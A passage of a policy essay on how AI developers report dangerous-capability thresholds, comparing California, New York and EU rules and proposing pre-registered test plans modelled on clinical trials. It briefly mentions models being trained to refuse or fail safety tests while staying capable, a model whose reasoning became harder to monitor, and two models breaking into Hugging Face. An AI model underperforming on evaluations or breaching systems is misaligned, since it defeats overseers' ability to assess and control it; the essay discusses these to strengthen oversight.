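The developer must also send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, though the Office can allow a short delay. The report must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", how the developer scored the evaluations, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This protects against selective reporting much better than a summary would.

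The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's argument that the risk is acceptable would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the developer must update the report. Of the requirements in the three instruments, this one comes closest to making a developer write down in advance what would change its conclusion. A developer could still choose conditions that are unlikely to occur.

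The public sees less than the AI Office. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out commercially sensitive information.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that even the AI Office may not recognize the judgments behind the results. One of her examples is from the GPT-6 Astra system card. Because the model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, a refusal in a capability test may not show whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, preferring to overestimate the model's abilities.

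The choice of how to score refusals can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, its score is 40% when refusals count as failures, 57% when they are left out and 70% when they count as successes. Only the first score is below a 50% cut-off. The Code requires a developer to explain its scoring method, but not to report what the other methods would have given. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of where developers make such choices, so that officials can compare how different companies make them.

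The Office will need enough staff for this. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit, in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A later study, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office also has help from a panel of 60 independent experts, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers.

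The three instruments give different answers to the same questions:

| Question | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer name the deciding metric before testing? | No | No, though it must describe its thresholds "in detail" | No, but it must define measurable tiers before release |
| Which changes must it explain? | Material changes to the framework | The same | Every update to the framework or model report |
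| By when? | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days after approval |
| To whom? | The public | The public | The AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
| Must old and new results both appear? | Not expressly; a summary is enough | The same | Yes, if relevant, but not the verdict under the old rule |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of turnover |

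### One switch under three laws

Suppose all three apply in March 2027 to Tarn, the hypothetical developer whose framework requires stronger safeguards once a model "substantially helps novices". Tarn's internal plan makes a laboratory trial the deciding test, with a cut-off of 20 percentage points, and the model scores 24. Tarn then replaces the trial with a written exam on which the model did poorly. A week later, it rewords the threshold to define a "novice" as someone with no scientific training.

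| Date | What Tarn does | Duty in California and New York | Duty under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Receives the trial result | None yet | None yet |
| 3 March | Replaces the trial in its internal plan | None, because the framework is unchanged | Keep a record of key decisions, for the AI Office if it asks |
| 10 March | Rewords the threshold | Publish the new text and a reason by 9 April | Send the new text and an explanation by 17 March |
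| 24 March | Releases the model | Publish a summary of assessments and results | Send a report with all relevant results |

In the two states, the public could read Tarn's verdict up to 16 days before it could read the wording the verdict depends on. If the summary left out the trial, Tarn would risk a lawsuit for misleading the public. Tarn would be safer mentioning the 24 points and adding that the participants were biology undergraduates. Once the new framework appeared, a careful reader could compare it with the old one and suspect that the new definition had changed the verdict. But Tarn would not have to confirm this, and nothing would reveal that the trial had once been decisive.

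The AI Office would be better placed to detect the switch. It would have the new wording and Tarn's explanation a week before the release, and the trial result by the release. If it asked for Tarn's records, it could find the original plan, the 20-point cut-off and the date Tarn dropped the trial. However, someone at the Office would have to suspect a switch and ask, and the public might still see only a summary.

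Now suppose that Tarn never wrote a plan, and that it leaves its framework unchanged because the framework already calls for a judgment based on all the evidence. Before the trial, everyone at Tarn expected it to be decisive. After the result comes in, Tarn opens its report with the written examination and describes the trial as small and inconclusive.

California and New York would probably catch nothing. Tarn has not modified its framework, its summary is accurate, and it can defend its conclusion as a reasonable judgment. The AI Office would receive the 24 points and could challenge Tarn's reasoning, but it could not establish that Tarn had changed its emphasis, because no document records the earlier emphasis. An employee might remember it, but could offer only that recollection as evidence.

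Both state laws penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by writing less down and keeping its promises vague. The Code requires measurable tiers, which gives developers who sign it a reason to be more precise.

### How much freedom developers should have over tests

There is a good case against letting legislators choose the tests. A law that named the tests used in 2025 would have been out of date by 2026, because many of them had saturated. Developers also know their models best and can replace a poor test in weeks, while a legislature may take years.

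Security is another reason to limit what the law requires developers to publish. A detailed public plan for testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons could show attackers which steps are hardest. Published test questions can also end up in a model's training data, which would make the test unreliable.

Tests can also be expensive. A laboratory trial needs participants, supervisors and time, and running both an old and a new version of it for each release could double the cost. The Code partly addresses this by letting developers reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

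These are reasons to let developers choose their tests, but not to let them choose after seeing the results. A developer can easily record its choice before a trial, and can keep the record confidential if publishing it would be dangerous. Immature science makes the timing more important, because noisy tests give developers more varied results to pick from. The cost of running two tests is a stronger objection, but it does not apply when a developer already has the old result, as Tarn does.

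A better argument against stricter disclosure is that developers who must report and explain every relevant result may run fewer tests, particularly ambitious ones that could go badly. The Code limits this risk by requiring evaluations that are at least state of the art. California and New York require developers to describe how they assess their thresholds but set no minimum standard for the tests, so a developer there could avoid an unfavorable result by never running the test.

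## Reporting rules that fix the measure before the result

None of these laws requires a developer to name the deciding test before running it. Medical researchers have had to do so for about two decades. A clinical trial measures many things, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and the researchers choose one of them, the primary outcome, to decide whether the treatment worked. If they choose a different one after seeing the results and don't disclose it, that is outcome switching, medicine's version of metric switching. Other researchers have used trials' public records to count how often it happens.

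### Heart trials before and after registration

The United States opened a public register of clinical trials in 2000, and in 2005 an international committee of medical editors made advance registration a condition for considering a trial for publication. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials from before and after 2000, using 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by America's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, when none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. From 2000 onwards, when all of them had registered, only 2 of 25 trials showed one.

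Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to make that their main measure after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, almost the same share as the earlier 57%.

The calculation shows that outcome switching could explain the whole fall, but not that it did. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparison treatments as an explanation because about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more involved in running its trials. They conclude that their small sample cannot show what caused the change.

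A medical researcher usually hopes to find an effect, but an AI developer testing for danger hopes to find none, and a weak trial makes that easy. Suppose a model raises the share of novices who complete a dangerous procedure from 25% to 45%. A trial with 20 people in each group would find no statistically significant difference almost three times out of four, while a trial with 200 in each group would almost always find one. Registration alone doesn't solve this problem, because a developer can register the small trial. The plan therefore also has to fix the size of the trial, and an inconclusive result has to count against the developer.

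### When nobody compares the report with the plan

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five were listed as endorsers of a widely used reporting guideline that lets researchers change their outcomes if they declare and explain the change, so *COMPare* counted declared changes as correct. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies that needed correcting. The published reports correctly presented only 76% of the planned primary outcomes and included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new.

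The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Both said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, although their trial reports included unplanned ones. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average of five months. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* replied that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", although the guideline calls only for disclosure.

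The *New England Journal* also argued that interested readers could compare the documents. The comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial, and few readers would spend that long. Goldacre's team did not judge whether each discrepancy changed a trial's conclusion, and many probably made no difference. But an earlier review they cite found that switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials where researchers had checked for this.

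Outcome switching remains common. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 articles covering more than 6,000 studies, mostly clinical trials, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome. The estimate includes some changes the researchers disclosed, so the share of undeclared switches is lower. The changes can be hard to spot. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials on digestive and liver diseases, most often in the timing of the measurement.

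The 2023 review describes an experiment in which sending peer reviewers information about each study's registration had no effect on discrepancies. In *Discrepancy review* (2022), researchers instead assigned one reviewer per manuscript specifically to compare it with its registration. They tried this on 21 manuscripts, and the authors acted on most of the reviewers' comments. This was only a feasibility study, but it suggests that a register works better when someone is assigned to compare the two documents.

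### Six parts of a rule for threshold reports

A rule for AI threshold reports can borrow from both medicine and central banking:

| Part of the rule | Practice behind it | Switching it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Dated specification of the measure | Trial registration; the Bundesbank's published formula | Choosing the deciding test, baseline, weights or definitions afterwards |
| Confidential deposit | Trial registers that keep every version | Rewriting the plan once the results are in |
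| Exclusions listed in advance | New Zealand's 1990 inflation agreement | Inventing a reason to discount a bad score |
| Letter when a threshold is met or cannot be ruled out | The Bank of England's open letters | Reinterpreting a close result as "not yet" |
| Old and new metrics side by side | Britain's two published price indices | Replacing a test or moving a cut-off to change the verdict |
| Outside measurement or checking | National statistics offices; the COMPare project | Any of these, if the developer does not declare it |

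The specification names the model version, the metric, the baseline, the cut-off and the rule for combining several tests. It also has to fix how the metric is calculated, because different calculations can give different numbers under the same name. METR's time horizon, for instance, is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts makes models' horizons 28% to 47% longer. A 12-hour horizon would become 15 to 18 hours, so a developer with a 16-hour cut-off could report a result above or below it by changing only the calculation.

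The choice of tasks can matter much more than the statistics. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The specification must also settle how to treat uncertainty. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the cut-off were 40 hours, the central estimate would put the model well below it, but the interval would not rule out that the model was above it. A developer that can choose between those two statements after the test still has a good deal of freedom in how it reports the result.

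If a plan would be dangerous to publish, the developer can deposit it with a regulator or an auditor. On the same day, it can publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Outsiders then know that the plan existed before the results, but can't see its contents. A developer could still deposit several plans and later reveal only the one that suits it, so the regulator or auditor should number the plans publicly and accept only one per model and threshold, unless the developer declares a revision.

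The depositary must also keep old versions. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* examined 292 trials at German university hospitals. In 41 of them, the researchers changed a primary outcome in the register after the trial began, and the final entry matched the published paper. A checker who compared the paper only with the latest entry would have missed the change.

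The developer lists the problems that allow it to discount a result, and has to apply this list of exclusions to reassuring results too. The report gives the score with and without each exclusion. The list also records what a high score on each test would mean, in case the test saturates.

The developer must publish a letter when the calculation in the specification shows that the model has met the threshold or that the developer cannot rule this out. The letter must appear within a week of the result and before any release. It gives the result, the likely explanation, the safeguards and the date by which each will be in place. It also includes a forecast that readers can check, such as the expected result of a further trial. The developer writes again every three months until it can rule the threshold out or has put all the required safeguards in place. Under this rule, Anthropic would have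 announced its finding about AI-accelerated research in a separate letter instead of a paragraph of a prospectus.

When a developer changes a metric, it reports both versions for a set period, such as one year or three releases, whichever is longer, and the stricter verdict applies during that time. METR already does part of this with its time horizon metric. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a human at least eight hours. It compared the old and new estimates and separated the effect of the new tasks from that of new testing software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still lists the results of both versions, along with the code and raw data.

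The outside body could do the measuring, as a statistics office does, or only check that the report matches the plan. Measuring is expensive and requires access to unreleased models, but checking takes little work. If twelve developers each released six models a year and had four thresholds, a checker would make 288 comparisons a year. At seven hours each, the upper end of what the COMPare team needed, this is about 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year. The checker also needs the right to disclose what the developer has made it leave out. METR had this right in its November assessment of Anthropic and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

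### A completed report

Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer, keeps its threshold for helping novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure and adopts this rule for its next model, Tarn 5. Tarn screens the model with a written exam, and if the model scores too high, a laboratory trial decides the verdict. The old exam was close to saturation, so Tarn recently introduced a harder one.

| Item | Tarn's entry |
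|---|---|
| Model | Tarn 5, release version, with safeguards removed for testing |
| Plan | Plan 1 of 1, deposited on 3 May 2027, before any test of this model |
| Meaning of "novice" | A biology undergraduate who has never done the procedure |
| Screening rule | No trial needed if the model scores below 45% on the new exam and below 60% on the old one |
| Meaning of a high exam score | The exam can no longer provide reassurance; not evidence of danger by itself |
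| Screening result | New exam 38%, old exam 71%, so the trial is required |
| Deciding metric | Share of novices who complete a harmless version of the procedure within three days |
| Baseline | Novices with a search engine and no AI model |
| Size of trial | 100 people in each group |
| Cut-off | Met if the difference is 20 points or more; ruled out if the whole 95% interval is below 20; otherwise "cannot be ruled out" |
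| Permitted exclusions | People who used another AI model; equipment failure |
| Result without exclusions | 41 of 100 with Tarn 5, 24 of 100 with a search engine: 17 points (interval 4 to 30) |
| Result with exclusions | Two people in the search group used a chatbot and finished. Without them, 41 of 100 against 22 of 98: 19 points (interval 6 to 31) |
| Evidence outside the plan | Experts spent two days questioning the model and found no reason for a stricter verdict |
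| Verdict | Cannot be ruled out |
| Letter | Published on 11 June 2027. Stronger safeguards will be in place before release. A trial with 400 people in each group will finish by 30 August; Tarn expects a difference of 10 to 20 points. Next letter: 11 September |
| Outside check | One discrepancy found. Tarn's draft counted everyone who finished within five days, not three. Tarn has corrected it |

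Without the overlap period, Tarn would have used only the new exam. It would not have had to run the trial, and it would have reported that Tarn 5 was safely below the threshold. Tarn's plan also required it to exclude the two people who broke the rules. Excluding them moved the result towards the cut-off, because they had made the search group look better.

The checker's discovery also mattered because a longer period gives the slower group time to catch up. Within five days, 52 people with the model and 40 with a search engine had finished, a difference of only 12 points. Reporting this figure would not have changed the formal verdict, since the interval would still have reached above 20, but it would have made Tarn's result look much safer than it was.

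The rule also gives Tarn a reason to run a larger trial. With 100 people in each group, the interval extends about 13 points either way, so Tarn can rule the threshold out only if the difference is about 7 points or less. With 400 in each group, a difference of 13 points would be low enough. A developer that is confident its model is safe can therefore run a larger trial to prove it, instead of accepting the stronger safeguards that come with a small one.

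### Existing proposals for common metrics and audits

In this example Tarn still writes its own plan, and a developer that expects to do badly could write a lenient one. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes giving all developers the same measures. Standards bodies would break each dangerous capability down into "precursory capabilities", the skills a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. The Frontier Model Forum could first build agreement among developers, and frameworks would later refer to the finished standard.

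A common list of precursor capabilities would prevent a developer from inventing a convenient measure and let outsiders compare companies directly. But a precursor is necessary, not sufficient, so its absence is much more informative than its presence. A model that cannot troubleshoot an experiment probably cannot guide a novice through one, but a model that can troubleshoot may still fail at other steps. The standard would therefore work well as an alert but poorly as a final verdict. Because standards bodies take time to reach consensus, they would do better to standardize the capabilities and let the tests for them change.

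An auditor could choose the measure for each case instead. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors get deep access to developers' confidential information and define their own metrics and criteria. The auditors would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and the public would get a summary. They would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. This would help when a developer keeps modifying a model after release.

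The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so even a good audit partly depends on the developer's honesty. An easier step is to ask the developer specific questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered for GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

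Auditors have incentives too. A developer that pays for its audit and can choose among several firms may look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent this, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI models and would probably gain from a larger market for audits, but they also know from that work where current assessments fall short.

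Martino Lena proposes a public list of evaluation choices, which would leave each choice to the developer but make it visible. The list would follow the stages in the Code of Practice, and developers would record what they decided at each stage and why. She would include decisions that no test can settle, such as OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Her proposal would complement a deposit well, because the list identifies the choices that matter and the deposit shows whether the developer made them before or after the results.

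### Worn-out tests, gaming and surprises

The most practical objection to fixing measures is that AI tests don't last. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of these tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Work like this cannot be scored automatically. If the most informative tests depend on expert judgment, a numerical cut-off may seem out of date.

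However, the rule fixes a measure for only one assessment, which may take only a few weeks, and the developer can write a new plan for the next model. Saturation is a serious problem for a threshold that names one test indefinitely, as xAI's did. A developer can also set the terms of an expert judgment in advance. It can name the graders, write the question they will answer, hide from them which work came from the model, and decide how many have to agree. METR's graders could have settled beforehand what would make an evaluation "useful". The graders still use their judgment, but the developer can no longer replace them or change the question after hearing their answer.

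Gaming is harder to prevent. Goodhart's law applies to safety tests, but here the developer benefits from a low score. If it knows the questions, it can train the model to refuse or fail them while the model remains capable of similar tasks. A public specification should therefore describe how the test will be built without giving the questions. It might state that an outside body will pick 20 software flaws made public after the model's training ended. OpenAI used more recent flaws when it retested Astra, although it chose them itself. If an outside body draws the questions at random, the developer has less to train against, but it can still weaken the model on a whole subject just for the test, which only someone with access to the training process could detect.

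The *Annals* editors' remark about the altar reflected a reasonable concern that a measure chosen in advance can turn out to be wrong. AI developers face bigger surprises than most medical researchers. No test plan would have included two of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. A developer that ignored such an incident because it wasn't in the plan would defeat the rule's purpose.

The solution is to let unplanned evidence, such as an incident, an expert's discovery or an unexpected result, make the verdict stricter at once. To make the verdict more lenient, the developer has to write a new plan and run a new test. This rule resembles the ceiling on inflation that Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe recommended. The drawback is more false alarms, since a developer that looks at enough unplanned evidence will eventually find something worrying. After a false alarm, Tarn would have to keep extra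 safeguards in place for a few months and pay for another trial. That is tolerable occasionally, but if it happened with every model, developers would start to avoid looking for such evidence.

### Where the comparison with central banks fails

A statistics office publishes inflation every month whatever the central bank wants, but nobody publishes a monthly figure for dangerous capability. The developer decides when to test, builds or commissions most of the tests, and may be the only one with access to the model. The outside check in the proposed rule is only a partial substitute for a statistics office, because the checker can confirm that Tarn followed its plan without knowing whether the plan was good.

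Steps on the inflation scale are also comparable, since a rise from 2% to 3% and a rise from 3% to 4% both add one percentage point. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no such scale, because every available measure is related to capability but not identical to it. Even time horizons, which use ordinary units of time, have this problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking a human 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Converting an old cut-off into a new one is therefore harder than it was for Britain to replace one price index with another, and a developer that reports both metrics may still not know which cut-offs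 are equivalent.

A central bank's target measures nearly the same thing the public cares about, so people notice a misleading index when they go shopping. A safety threshold stands for a risk of catastrophe that nobody can observe directly, and a good record is weak evidence that the risk is low. A model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and its record would then look the same as a harmless model's.

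The two cases differ even more in what follows a miss. High inflation did harm in Britain after 2021, but the Bank of England raised interest rates and inflation came down. The Governor's letters could wait for the inflation figure because the Bank could still correct the miss. If a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model, or if someone uses the model to start an epidemic, a letter three months later is too late to help. The proposed rule therefore requires a letter because of what a model can do, rather than harm it has done, and the developer has to publish it before releasing the model.
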